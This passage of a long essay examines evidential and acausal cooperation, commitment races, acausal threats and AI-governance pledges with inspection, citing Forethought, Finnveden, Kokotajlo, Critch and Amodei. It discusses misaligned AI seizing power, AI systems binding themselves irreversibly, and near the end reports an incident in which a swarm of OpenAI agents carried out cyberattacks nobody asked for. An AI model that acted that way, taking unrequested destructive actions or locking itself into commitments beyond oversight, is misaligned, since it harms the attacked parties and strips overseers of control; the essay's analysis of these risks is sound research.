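Ordinary game theory predicts no cooperation here. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice, which in this setting means that all the agents serve only themselves. Treutlein instead uses dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A dependency equilibrium is a set of beliefs about what everyone will do, and it allows their choices to be linked. Every action a player might take must be the best one for her, given what taking it would indicate about the others. Mutual cooperation between the near-copies in the prisoner's dilemma is one example.

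Treutlein proves that any outcome that makes some agents better off than the Nash equilibrium, and none worse off, is a dependency equilibrium. This includes the Nash bargaining solution, but also deals in which one side takes nearly all the gain, so the agents also need a focal point. Even the Nash solution may not keep every agent in the deal, because some of them can occasionally do better with a smaller compromise among themselves. It is also unclear what "no deal" means when nobody negotiates. Treutlein also takes the links between agents as given and offers no method for estimating their strength.

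### When to move a dollar

The compromise needed for moral public goods is simpler than Alice and Bob's, because everyone values the same good. Oesterheld pointed out in 2017 that a group whose members have some shared concerns and many private ones could gain by moving resources to the shared ones. Forethought turns this into a test for how to spend one dollar.

Suppose a dollar spent on an agent's idiosyncratic good is worth 1 to her, and a dollar spent on the consensus good is worth m. If she moves a dollar from the first to the second, each other agent becomes more likely to do the same. Let T be the sum of these increases in probability over all the agents who would fund the consensus good, counting her as 1. Let S be the same sum over only the agents who share her idiosyncratic good, again counting her as 1.

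If she moves her dollar, she can expect T more dollars to go to the consensus good, which is worth m × T to her. She can also expect S fewer dollars to go to her idiosyncratic good, which costs her S. Moving the dollar pays if

m × T > S.

Suppose one of the galaxy owners values her own simulations a thousand times as much as the consensus good, so m = 1/1000. Nobody else wants simulations of her, so S = 1. A million distant agents could fund the consensus good, and her choice to fund it makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do so. T is then about 10,000 and m × T is 10, so she can expect ten times as much value as she gives up. She would break even at a tenth of a percentage point. If she were a causal decision theorist, she would not count any other agent's choice, so T and S would both be 1 and she would keep the dollar for her simulations.

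Copies can reverse the result. Suppose she also has a hundred exact copies who always choose as she does and value the same simulations. S rises to 101, while T rises only to about 10,100. She now stands to lose 101 and gain about 10, so she should keep funding simulations.

A larger universe doesn't solve this problem. A universe with a thousand times as many agents of every kind also has a thousand times as many copies of her, so the ratio of T to S stays about the same. A larger universe helps without limit only if her idiosyncratic good is tied to her alone, such as her own comfort, because S then remains 1 however many copies exist. If the universe is infinite, T and S may both be infinite, and she would need some way to compare how common the two groups are. Treutlein avoids this difficulty by assuming a finite number of agents, though he considers an infinite universe the most likely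 kind that would be large enough.

Forethought suggests that moving one dollar to the consensus good could produce more than $10³⁰ worth of it if a great many correlated agents value that good but have few other values in common. Its authors disagree about how often agents who decide alike also have the same idiosyncratic values, and therefore about how large the multiplier is.

### Free-riders and sole rulers

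Each galaxy owner could do slightly better by cheating on the agreement. An owner who reasons evidentially cannot count on that gain, because her cheating is evidence that others will cheat too. Even an imperfect correlation can change her decision. In the example with a million distant agents, most would make the same choice whether or not she contributed, and she would benefit from what they funded either way. But if she keeps her dollar, she saves 1 and loses an expected 10.

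Forethought says that evidential cooperation removes the incentive to free-ride. This is true among agents whose decisions are correlated, but other agents can still enjoy the consensus good without contributing to it. Oesterheld thinks these free-riders don't matter to the cooperators, who decide based on how many agents are correlated with them, not on how many will defect. Human cooperation usually works differently, because people want to know that those they help will do their part.

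The same reasoning applies to a sole ruler. In Forethought's main model, she gave nothing to the consensus good because she valued her idiosyncratic good five billion times as much. Suppose a trillion equally rich rulers elsewhere value the consensus good as she does, but none of them shares her idiosyncratic good. Suppose also that her choice makes each of them one percentage point more likely to choose the same. T is then ten billion and m × T is 2, which puts her in the same position as each of the ten billion taxpayers under the levy. Like them, she would keep $100 for basics and put the rest into the consensus good.

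Forethought therefore concludes that evidential cooperation makes funding for consensus goods depend much less on who holds power on Earth. This is in tension with its advice to spread power widely, insofar as that advice is meant to get such goods funded. Dividing the ruler's wealth among ten billion people adds little funding if her T is large enough, although consensus goods still depend on taxpayers if it is too small.

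Forethought recommends both policies, which makes sense under uncertainty, but they carry different risks. A tax needs only majority support, and voters need no view on decision theory to support it. Under a sole ruler, funding for the consensus good depends on one person's reasoning and values. She might follow causal decision theory, or not care about what happens in places she can't affect, and in either case she would give the consensus good nothing. The hope that a dictator would reason her way to generosity is therefore a weak reason to worry less about dictatorship. Anyone who wanted to seize power could also offer that hope as a reassurance, whether or not they meant to act on it.

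The two routes might also fund different goods. Taxpayers would choose goods that people on Earth agree on, while a ruler who reasons evidentially would look for goods that many kinds of distant minds value. Forethought thinks that goods with this wider agreement are more likely to be objectively best, if anything is. But it acknowledges that the civilisations capable of such cooperation might share a preference for survival and growth, which are useful for almost any aim and may have no value in themselves.

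### What encouragement would involve

People today know almost nothing about what distant agents want. Oesterheld therefore favours steps that would help regardless of what they want, such as research and making sure that future AI systems reason well about decisions. He considers writing a compromise among distant agents' values directly into an AI, but warns that if the theory is wrong, the AI will go on serving those values for no reason. An AI that works out for itself why to cooperate could correct its makers' mistakes, and could stop cooperating if it found that there were no other agents.

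Developers would still have to give such an AI good values of its own. If m equally powerful civilisations form a compromise, each contributes about 1/m of its content, and that share is worthless if the civilisation's AI has worthless goals. As a fallback, Oesterheld proposes giving the AI aims that are easy to trade with in case it fails to adopt its makers' values. He takes the idea from a 2014 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also hoped that deciding to build AI open to trade might make other civilisations more likely to do the same.

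Bostrom has since argued more broadly, in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), that there may be a "cosmic host", meaning powerful agents whose preferences or agreements prevail at the largest scale, and that any norms they have would bear on how we build AI. He thinks we may have both moral and self-interested reasons to create a superintelligence that respects those norms, and that it could be unwise to insist that human norms prevail whatever the consequences. This argument doesn't depend on correlated decisions, since a member of the host might be able to affect us directly. It also gives agents weight partly because of their power, whereas evidential cooperation gives weight to those who decide as we do, however weak they are.

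Later decision-makers will know more than we do about other civilisations and will decide how to use the resources of space, so Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* asks how people today could influence them. If humans build aligned AI, meaning AI that does what they intend, he would leave most of these questions to a wiser future society. He sees the urgent task as avoiding irreversible mistakes, such as a rash promise made in a commitment race. He also suggests that it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and we are more competent.

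If the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its makers did not intend, Finnveden sees two ways evidential cooperation could still help. The AI might treat humanity better, perhaps leaving us a solar system instead of killing us. This would require some distant agents to care specifically about preserving civilisations like ours, and to value that more than other uses of the same resources. The AI might also trade with distant civilisations and avoid conflict with them. Finnveden's best guess is that evidential cooperation makes it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to influence how AI treats alien civilisations. This estimate relies on his intuition that we would care a little about aliens' values anyway.

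Some implications concern people's choices today. Suppose a supporter of one faction can either fight a rival faction or pay for something both sides want, such as a lower risk of human extinction. If she chooses the shared aim, that is evidence that the rival faction's supporters on distant planets will also stop fighting hers. Finnveden guesses that his choices are at least 10% as much evidence about what people with different values will choose as about what people who share his values will choose, so he should give other people's values at least a tenth of the weight he gives his own. But he doubts that this changes much about the rivalry between AI companies or between the United States and China. He does not see those as mainly contests between visions for the universe, and cares more about which side is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

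Finnveden finds it harder to say whether we should help misaligned AI systems elsewhere get what they want in the hope that they will do the same for us. Their minds probably differ from ours more than those of evolved aliens do, so our choices may be weak evidence about theirs. He does not think the possibility of such cooperation makes alignment work much less valuable. It might be worth designing AI so that, if alignment fails, the system has values that make it a good partner for others, but he finds it difficult to tell which changes would do more good than harm.

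## The case for leaving acausal questions until later

Finnveden's estimates of how much weight to give aliens and misaligned AI systems rest on guesses about minds nobody has encountered, and he would leave most of those guesses to other people. One can consistently think that acausal reasoning may matter a great deal and that it should not guide decisions now. Several of the people who have thought hardest about it hold roughly that view.

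### Why later decision-makers are better placed

Finnveden would leave acausal questions until later because later decision-makers will know more about other civilisations and will control the resources of space. A compromise between human and alien values has little use until someone has those resources to allocate. He thinks the present task is to hand the future to a healthy and philosophically competent civilisation, and he notes that people already had reason to want this. Someone who rejects evidential cooperation entirely could work towards the same goal.

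Waiting does little harm if acausal arguments would barely change today's priorities, and Finnveden works through two cases where that seems true. If something other than AI wipes out humanity, aliens may settle some of the space we would have used, so a person who gives weight to alien values should mind our extinction slightly less. If a misaligned AI seizes power, it pursues values that some distant AI systems may share, so perhaps that person should mind a takeover slightly less too. Finnveden doubts that either adjustment would halve the value of preventing the disaster. People must also divide their effort between the two dangers, so the adjustments partly cancel out.

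Another of Finnveden's examples gives a larger number. Suppose ten times as many agents share someone's view of what counts as suffering as share her idea of a good future, but their choices are only half as strongly linked to hers. Reducing suffering then becomes five times as valuable to her. A factor of five would change what a charity funds. But he chose both inputs for illustration, and nobody has data on either. Better knowledge could greatly raise or lower that factor, so a charity that acted on it now might well have to reverse its decision.

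Some supporters of evidential cooperation reply that people may be able to influence whether AI systems cooperate with distant agents only while they are still building those systems. The obvious step would be to give AI a decision theory that recommends such cooperation. Wei Dai, known for his work on decision theory, doubts that anyone will solve decision theory in time. So many problems remain open that he would not be comfortable letting an AI use a theory specified by humans for such consequential decisions. He would rather make AI philosophically competent and let it solve decision theory before it makes such decisions. A supporter who replied to him agreed with much of this, but pointed out that nobody had great ideas for aligning AI when that field began either.

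The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2021 essay that exact copies can in a real sense control each other's choices, however far apart they are. But he strongly suspects that any attempt to influence the wider universe this way, with our current understanding, will look very misguided in hindsight, even if the decision theory behind it is right. He borrows Bostrom's image of a "ladder of deliberation", on which an action looks good at one rung, bad at the next, and good again at the one after, and he thinks we are still on an early rung.

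### A race to commit

An early mistake matters more if nobody can undo it. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how intelligent agents could make early, irreversible mistakes because each is trying to get ahead of the others.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

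| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A goes straight | 5, 1 | −15, −15 |

If A throws her steering wheel out of the window and B sees it, B does best to swerve, because he then gets 1 instead of −15. A gets 5. But B could have done the same to A, so each wants to be first. In a commitment race like this, each party hurries to bind itself first so that the others must give way.

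Now suppose each driver must decide whether to throw out the wheel without knowing what the other has done, and that a driver who keeps the wheel always swerves. Let q be the probability that the other driver has thrown theirs out. Throwing out the wheel has an expected payoff of 5(1 − q) − 15q, or 5 − 20q, and keeping it has an expected payoff of 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q. Throwing it out is better when q is less than 1/9, so a driver who is confident that the other has kept their wheel has a reason to throw out their own. If each throws out the wheel with probability 1/9, neither can do better by changing strategy. They then crash once in every 81 games on average, and each expects about 2.78 instead of the 3 they would get if both always kept their wheels.

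Agents who never meet cannot observe each other's commitments, but they may be able to predict them. Kokotajlo therefore uses "first" to refer to the order in which an agent learns things and makes choices, which may differ from clock time. He considers agents who care only about the consequences of their actions, not about how their options came about. Such an agent gives way to any commitment it learns of before making its own, so it has a reason to commit before thinking much about the others. The agents would do better as a group if they learned more before committing.

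In one example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each resolve early on to punish bullies severely, but they define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet many years later, their resolutions lock them into all-out war.

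Two reasonable rules for dividing territory can conflict. Suppose the systems must divide 100 units, both get nothing without a deal, and the second system has no use for more than 40 units. The Nash solution gives the first system 60 units and the second 40, because that division maximises the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 71.4 and 28.6, so that each gets 71.4% of the most it could use. If each system has bound itself to the rule that favours it, together they demand about 111 units, even though either rule would have been much better for both than a war.

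One objection is that people rarely make brutal threats or fight ruinous battles, so AI systems might not either. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by changing its own code, and could more easily convince others that it had. Yudkowsky is more confident that good reasoners would find a way out of the race. Kokotajlo hopes so, but worries that an AI might be caught in one before it can change how it reasons. His argument is informal, and he does not claim to be certain that the problem is serious. How likely such a war would be depends on how much the systems learn before they can bind themselves.

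The ability to make binding commitments can also help agents cooperate. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) that one AI could promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma only if the other had committed to the same strategy. The danger comes from commitments that don't depend on what the other side has committed to.

An agent can also make many commitments at once by becoming updateless, which means following whatever policy it would have chosen before it learned about its situation. Kokotajlo resolved to do this when he first heard of it, and is now glad that he could not bind himself. Carlsmith asks which earlier state of knowledge the agent should use to choose the policy. A person who grew up in a religion she now rejects would not want to live by the policy she would have chosen as a child. An AI that bound itself early in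 its development might likewise no longer want to follow its policy.

### Threats, and the cost of knowing too much

An acausal threat also relies on prediction. A distant agent might decide to create something we hate in its own part of the universe unless we devote some of our resources to its aims. It sends no message, but expects us to work out that it has made this decision, and it tries to predict whether we will comply.

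Suppose the agent would lose 1 unit of value by carrying out the threat and gain 10 if we complied. If r is the probability that we comply, its expected gain from threatening us is 10r − (1 − r), which is positive when r is above 1/11, or about 9%. If it is sure we would refuse, it has no reason to threaten us. The people most at risk are therefore those who study such agents closely and would still comply whenever that seemed less bad than refusing. Working out who might be threatening us could do harm if we have not yet settled on a policy of refusal.

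Forethought observes that if a group can coordinate to fund what all its members want, someone might also find it easier to threaten the group with something they all dislike. It doesn't think the threatened parties would end up worse off on balance by their own standards, since they would also gain from cooperating. The exception may be people who care mainly about preventing bad outcomes, such as severe suffering, because they would bear the risk of threats against their values while benefiting less from the cooperation. The people with the most to lose from a plan to promote acausal cooperation on everyone's behalf may therefore not be the ones promoting it.

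Evidential cooperation relies on correlation, not prediction, so it is much less vulnerable to threats. But an evidential reasoner loses influence once she knows what the others will choose, as in Oesterheld's example of the postal worker.

Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, argues that other kinds of evidence are worth having. (EDT is evidential decision theory.) Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. Alice thinks their decisions are equally likely to be perfectly linked or not linked at all. If she sends the money without finding out which, she can expect to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1, or 50 cents, compared with not sending it. Now suppose each of them can pay 10 cents to find out, and Bob will follow the same plan as Alice if they are linked. If Alice pays to find out and sends the money only if they are linked, she gains $2 half the time and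 nothing otherwise, so she can expect to gain $1 minus the 10 cents, or 90 cents.

Learning whether Bob thinks like her is therefore useful to Alice, but learning what he has chosen can take away her influence. This complicates the argument for deferring to people who know more. If they mostly learn what distant agents value and how those agents reason, they will cooperate better than we would. But they may have less reason to cooperate than we do now if they also learn what those agents have done.

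An evidential reasoner could also lose some gains from cooperation by building a successor too soon. Finnveden imagines that Alice and Bob each choose an AI to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, in which a player can pay $1 to send the other $10. Each can choose an AI that always defects or one that cooperates when its choice is linked to the other AI's. If both chose the second kind, the AIs would almost certainly make the same choice and each side would gain $9. But if Alice thinks her choice of AI tells her nothing about Bob's, she will choose the one that always defects to save her dollar, even though the AIs could have had the link that she and Bob lacked. This is another reason for developers not to let early AI systems design their successors' attitudes to cooperation.

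### Critch's reply to the fears

Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about cooperation between programs, argued in 2023 that acausal trade poses no powerful information hazard (knowledge that is itself dangerous) once people reason about it clearly and carefully. Several people had told him that thinking about the subject had harmed the mental health of people they knew. He blamed the way others had presented it, especially stories in which a particular agent simulates us and might treat us badly.

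Critch thinks such stories get the mechanism wrong. Reaching an agreement by simulating another civilisation, which may be simulating us in turn, takes more computation than having each side write an argument or proof about the other, as programs that read each other's source code can do. Bargaining with one civilisation at a time is also inefficient, because many civilisations can simultaneously reward something they all value. They can also agree on norms and refuse to trade with those who break them, so we have little reason to focus on the worst partner we can imagine.

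Critch expects the norms that many civilisations would agree on to look familiar, an idea he calls acausal normalcy. His main example is respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a family's fence or a national border, which others should cross only with consent. On a cosmic scale, aliens would need our consent before visiting Earth, and distant civilisations would need it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. He compares the search for such norms to what moral philosophers already do. He also expects the norms to tolerate civilisations that take their time, because almost everyone would want enough time to discover them.

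If Critch is right, the case for leaving acausal questions until later is much stronger, because a civilisation that behaves decently and keeps thinking has little to fear from waiting. But the theorems show only that agents can reach agreements by reasoning about each other, not which agreements they would choose, and Critch leaves a full argument for respecting boundaries to another time. One reader objected that a very powerful civilisation might have little interest in cooperating. Critch doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey these norms automatically, and he doesn't think the norms make AI safety less important.

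Critch and Kokotajlo disagree less than they seem to. Critch's reassurance applies to agents who reason carefully, and Kokotajlo worries that a race would push agents to commit before reasoning carefully. Both arguments are reasons to make sure nobody has to decide in a hurry.

### Some deals cannot wait

Waiting also has a downside. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit everyone involved only while they are still uncertain about the future. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.) For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both benefit from a policy against lightning only while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house.

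Suppose two parties each have a 50% chance of winning a contest. The winner will have 100 units of resources and the loser 25, and each party's satisfaction is the square root of what it has. Without a deal, each party's expected satisfaction is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. If they agree in advance to share the total equally, each is certain to have 62.5 units, for a satisfaction of about 7.91. Both prefer the deal, although it doesn't increase the resources either can expect. Once they know who has won, the winner would no longer agree to the deal, because sharing would reduce its satisfaction from 10 to 7.91.

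The gains could be far larger between two great powers. Forethought supposes that without a deal, either the United States or China will gain a decisive advantage, leaving the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. It also assumes that each country's satisfaction is the logarithm of the resources it controls. If each is equally likely to win, the gamble is worth only as much to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer to have 5,000 units each. Since each country needs only 100 units to do as well as it would by gambling, a deal creates a surplus of 9,800 units.

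The surplus falls to about 6,000 units when one side's chance of winning reaches 90%, and to about 900 at 99%. News could also make the odds more even, but on average it shrinks the surplus. For example, if one side's chance is 90% and news is equally likely to move it to 85% or 95%, the average surplus afterwards is about 5,600. By this reasoning, the two countries should make a deal as early as they can.

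Of these deals, the ones that depend on moral uncertainty conflict most directly with the advice to reflect first. In one of Forethought's examples, Ava and Ben each have 50 units of resources. There is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct, in which case Ava values every unit 100 times as much. Ben values resources the same either way. They agree that if the theory is correct, Ben will give Ava all 50 of his units, and if it isn't, Ava will give Ben 6 of hers. Ben's expected value rises from 50 to 50.4, and Ava's rises from 545 to about 1,040. If they first reflect until they know whether the theory is correct, one of them will no longer want the deal.

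Some acausal trades have the same structure. In LessWrong's example, one agent needs time and the other needs space, and both gain by adopting a rule before they know which kind of world they are in. But a contest between two countries will be decided whether or not anyone studies it, whereas we may stay ignorant of distant civilisations until someone, or some AI, works out what they are like. Forethought's argument against delay is therefore stronger for agreements on Earth than for acausal ones.

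Forethought also takes the dangers of early deals seriously. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, quickly sold their vouchers for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. People who traded away claims to other stars before understanding what those claims were worth could make a similar mistake. Forethought nevertheless concludes that allowing some early deals, with safeguards, would be much better than allowing none.

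### What waiting asks of governance

If acausal questions should wait, governments and AI developers need to keep them open by not letting an AI system permanently bind itself, its successors or a human institution to a policy towards other agents. One proposed protocol for commitment races makes every commitment provisional for a fixed period, after which each party confirms or withdraws its own in light of what the others decide. The protocol could create a new race over the final decision, and nobody could impose it on agents elsewhere in the universe. But it could still stop an AI on Earth from binding itself as soon as it found a reason to.

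Forethought proposes safeguards that would still allow useful early deals. They include testing whether people understand what they are signing, limiting how much of their future resources they can commit (perhaps to 10%), and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise given what was known at the time. Early deals could also be limited to who owns resources, not how the owners use them. Two countries could then agree to share space while leaving later generations to decide what to do with it, including whether to cooperate with anyone beyond it.

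On this view, people also need time to reflect before anyone makes permanent decisions about space. Pledges between AI developers might provide some of that time, but the view does not specify how much is enough. A government could use the need for more reflection as an excuse to put off a decision forever, or to keep others from using resources it meant to claim itself, so the delay would need a review date and an agreed way to end it.

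Finnveden suggests keeping early AI systems away from these topics, which seems to conflict with Wei Dai's wish to let AI solve decision theory. Developers could reconcile the two by letting a system study decision theory in general while giving it no power to make commitments. They would wait to assign narrower tasks, such as predicting what particular distant agents have threatened or decided, until people could judge whether the answers were safe to have. A capable system might consider those questions without being asked, so developers would also need to check what it was reasoning about.

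## The case for governing AI by ordinary agreements

Unlike the partners in an acausal trade, AI developers and governments can talk to each other, sign agreements, inspect each other's work and punish anyone who cheats. A party with those tools has little need to treat its own choice as evidence about a rival's. Someone who holds this view can accept the whole argument for evidential cooperation and still think it adds almost nothing to coordination on AI among people on Earth.

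### Why AI safety goes short

AI safety raises much the same problem as the village's flood bank. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a report from researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions, argues that companies may do too little to make AI safe because they bear the costs of safety measures while everyone shares the benefits. States and research institutions have the same reason to free-ride.

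Suppose a safety measure would cost a company $1 billion and cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The measure is worth $10 billion to the world. A company that would bear 1% of the damage gains only $100 million, so it does better to hope that someone else pays. A country that would suffer a quarter of the damage gains $2.5 billion, so it would pay for the measure even if nobody else contributed.

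The economist Mancur Olson called parties in that country's position a privileged group, and Blomquist and colleagues think leading states may form one for AI safety. These states might enforce standards mainly to protect themselves, which would also benefit other countries. But great powers that each act alone could provoke one another into racing, which would undo some of that benefit.

Only some of what goes into AI safety is a public good. A method for testing a model remains just as useful to one laboratory when another uses it, and such methods tend to spread. But developing the method takes computing power, money and skilled people, which are scarce, and those who have them can keep them from others.

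International statements on AI had already used the language of public goods. As Blomquist and colleagues read them, a September 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice treated safety protocols and ways of verifying them as the public good, while the Manhattan Declaration of the same month treated scientific knowledge about AI as the public good. A United Nations advisory body included both, along with the institutions and infrastructure that countries need to use them.

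Much of AI safety is an ordinary public good. A person who cares about nobody else still wants to survive and wants the power grid to keep working, so she has reason to support safety rules. Safety is also a moral public good insofar as people value it for the sake of others, such as later generations or people in distant countries. Christiano listed reducing risks to human survival as a moral public good, but it is also an ordinary one.

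The difference affects what states will agree to. Governments that care only about their living citizens could still sign a treaty against disasters that would strike those citizens. They would have much less reason to pay to protect people who might live in a thousand years, so the moral part of safety could be underfunded even if every government kept the treaty.

### Which remedy fits which problem

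Blomquist and colleagues match types of remedy to how individual efforts combine, though they recommend no specific policy. Some goods, such as shared standards for assessing safety, depend on everyone's total effort. These standards need broad participation because developers could otherwise move to countries with laxer rules. Other goods depend on the weakest effort. If unsafe development in any one country can endanger the rest, every country with AI developers needs at least basic monitoring. A third type, such as a breakthrough in proving mathematically that a program will behave as intended, depends on the single best effort, so it makes sense to concentrate resources and then share the result.

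Avoiding a race between developers fits better into a fourth type, mutual restraint, which exists only while everyone refrains from doing something. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, took the term from the economist Scott Barrett and applied it to a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligence. Restraint needs no shared budget, but it is hard to enforce. AI Impacts compared the technical problem of making AI safe to deflecting an asteroid, which some country would probably do for its own sake. It expected a serious attempt to solve the safety problem as long as governments were not racing.

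Barrett's main example of restraint is the taboo on using nuclear weapons. No country has used one in war since 1945, although some had military reasons to and there was no world government to stop them. AI Impacts hoped that a similar taboo might develop around AI if the major powers understood the danger equally well. Restraint in AI depends more on inspection, though, because a developer might train a dangerous model in secret, whereas everyone would know if a country used a nuclear weapon.

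Sharing safety research can make rivals' AI more capable, a problem Blomquist and colleagues call the safety-capability paradox. Developers can usually share incident response plans or designs for a shutdown mechanism without making anyone's AI more powerful. But research on reliability or alignment often makes systems more capable, so a state may not want its rivals to have it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could pass on such work, or that developers could publish the main principles and withhold sensitive details.

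The report also warns that the term "global public good" could do harm. The few companies and states that create most of the risk might use the idea of a shared duty to avoid their own duties. Poorer countries might fear that safety rules would slow their development, as they feared emissions limits would. Climate negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but some have heavier ones.

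### Two ways out of a race

Blomquist and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma between states. Each would prefer a world in which all of them invest in safety, but each fears that a rival will spend the same resources on offensive AI or economic advantage. Companies face a similar choice. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each pace their work so that safety research keeps up, or race. Their payoffs are the ones the near-copies faced, with A's first:

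| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the standard analysis, both race and get 1.

They could escape by evidential reasoning, which favours pacing when the probability that they choose alike is above 5/7.

They could also escape by making matching pledges. Each promises to pace if it can verify that the other is pacing, and to race otherwise. The choice is now between pledging and racing:

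| | B pledges | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pledges | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A races | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither developer can now race alone, because a rival that had pledged would see it and race too. If B races, A gets 1 whether or not it has pledged. If B pledges, A gets 3 by pledging and only 1 by racing. So pledging never leaves A worse off, and it raises A's expected payoff if there is any chance that B will pledge too. If A puts that chance at 10%, pledging has an expected payoff of 1.2, compared with 1 for racing.

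The 10% can be an ordinary forecast that stays the same whatever A does. A causal decision theorist would sign the pledge, and so would a developer that thought its rival reasoned completely differently. The pledge requires only that each side can observe the other and respond in time.

The first table may also exaggerate the temptation to race, since a developer that causes a disaster may suffer from it. Suppose racing alone carries a 10% chance of a disaster that the racer values at −20. The expected payoff falls from 5 to 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, less than the 3 from pacing together. Each developer then wants to pace as long as the other does, and needs only reassurance that the other will. Persuading developers that the danger to themselves is real could therefore partly replace a treaty.

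Matching becomes harder with more rivals. If a developer's pledge takes effect only when all five of its rivals sign, and each has an independent 80% chance of signing, the pledge has about a 33% chance of taking effect. The developers could lower the threshold to fewer than five signatures, as an assurance contract can, or ask a government to bind them all.

### When inspection is weak

Suppose both developers have signed and B keeps its word, but A could race in secret. Let d be the probability that inspectors catch A in time for B to respond. If A cheats, it gets 1 if caught and 5 if not, for an expected payoff of 5 − 4d. If A keeps the pledge, it gets 3. A therefore does better by cheating when d is below 1/2.

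Penalties reduce the amount of inspection needed. If A would also lose 6 when caught, through fines or lost contracts, cheating has an expected payoff of 5 − 10d, which is better than complying only when d is below 1/5.

If inspection is weak and there are no penalties, evidential reasoning could still help. Let p be the probability that both developers secretly make the same choice, to keep the pledge or to break it, and suppose that either one will race if it catches the other cheating. A's expected payoffs are

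keeping the pledge: 3p + (1 − p)d

breaking it: p + (1 − p)(5 − 4d).

Keeping the pledge is better when 2p > 5(1 − p)(1 − d).

| Chance of catching a cheat | Probability of a match needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 71% |
| 25% | 65% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 60% | 50% |

With no inspection, the developers need as much correlation as the near-copies did at the start. Better inspection lowers that requirement. When inspection reaches 60%, the required probability that A and B make the same choice falls to 50%, which A could expect even if B tossed a coin. Above 60%, A should keep its word even if it thinks B's choice is uncorrelated with its own and B is as likely to cheat as not.

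Evidential reasoning could therefore help most when developers can hide what they do. But those developers may not be very alike. A secret military project and a company in another country differ in their aims, their staff and the people they answer to.

Leading AI companies have more in common, since they build similar systems, hire from the same pool of researchers and face similar pressure from investors. However, even a long record of matching behaviour is weak evidence for the kind of correlation the argument depends on. If investors push two companies to race, both will race, but if one decides to resist its investors, that may be little evidence that the other would. The companies also watch each other closely. Once a rival has announced its plans, a developer's own choice gives it almost no further evidence about those plans, as in Oesterheld's example of the postal worker.

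### From a conditional pledge to inspectors

Developers made several pledges in 2026, which differed in what each company would do without its rivals. According to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had by June made a pledge that applied only if every rival did the same. The post called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." Matching pledges among many rivals are safe to make, but they change nothing if one rival is sure to refuse.

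Anthropic's chief executive also wanted legislation. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he called for mandatory third-party tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and for a government agency that could block or withdraw models with unacceptable risks. He compared this agency to the one that certifies aircraft in the United States.

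An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Amodei (2026) took up the phrase two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two developments had convinced him that progress had to slow down. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and in an incident involving Hugging Face, another AI company, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

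Amodei's plan had three steps, and each needed the agreement of more parties than the last. In the first, Anthropic committed, without waiting for anyone else, to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He noted that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. The third was an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

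Amodei called the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace, so his plan puts inspection first. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also argued that companies should set voluntary standards while they wait for legislation, and that permanent evaluators would make this work better.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company would adopt such evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Of the three leaders of similar companies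 who considered the same argument, only two promised to let evaluators in. Altman was responding to Amodei's promise when he made his own, so we don't need acausal reasoning to explain why their promises match.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives an account of how such matches come about. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and thinks customers and the press can have a similar effect. All of this works through ordinary cause and effect. But the blogger Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company trying to lead the field in order to set a good example also pushes its rivals to race harder towards superintelligence.

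### What the inspectors could see

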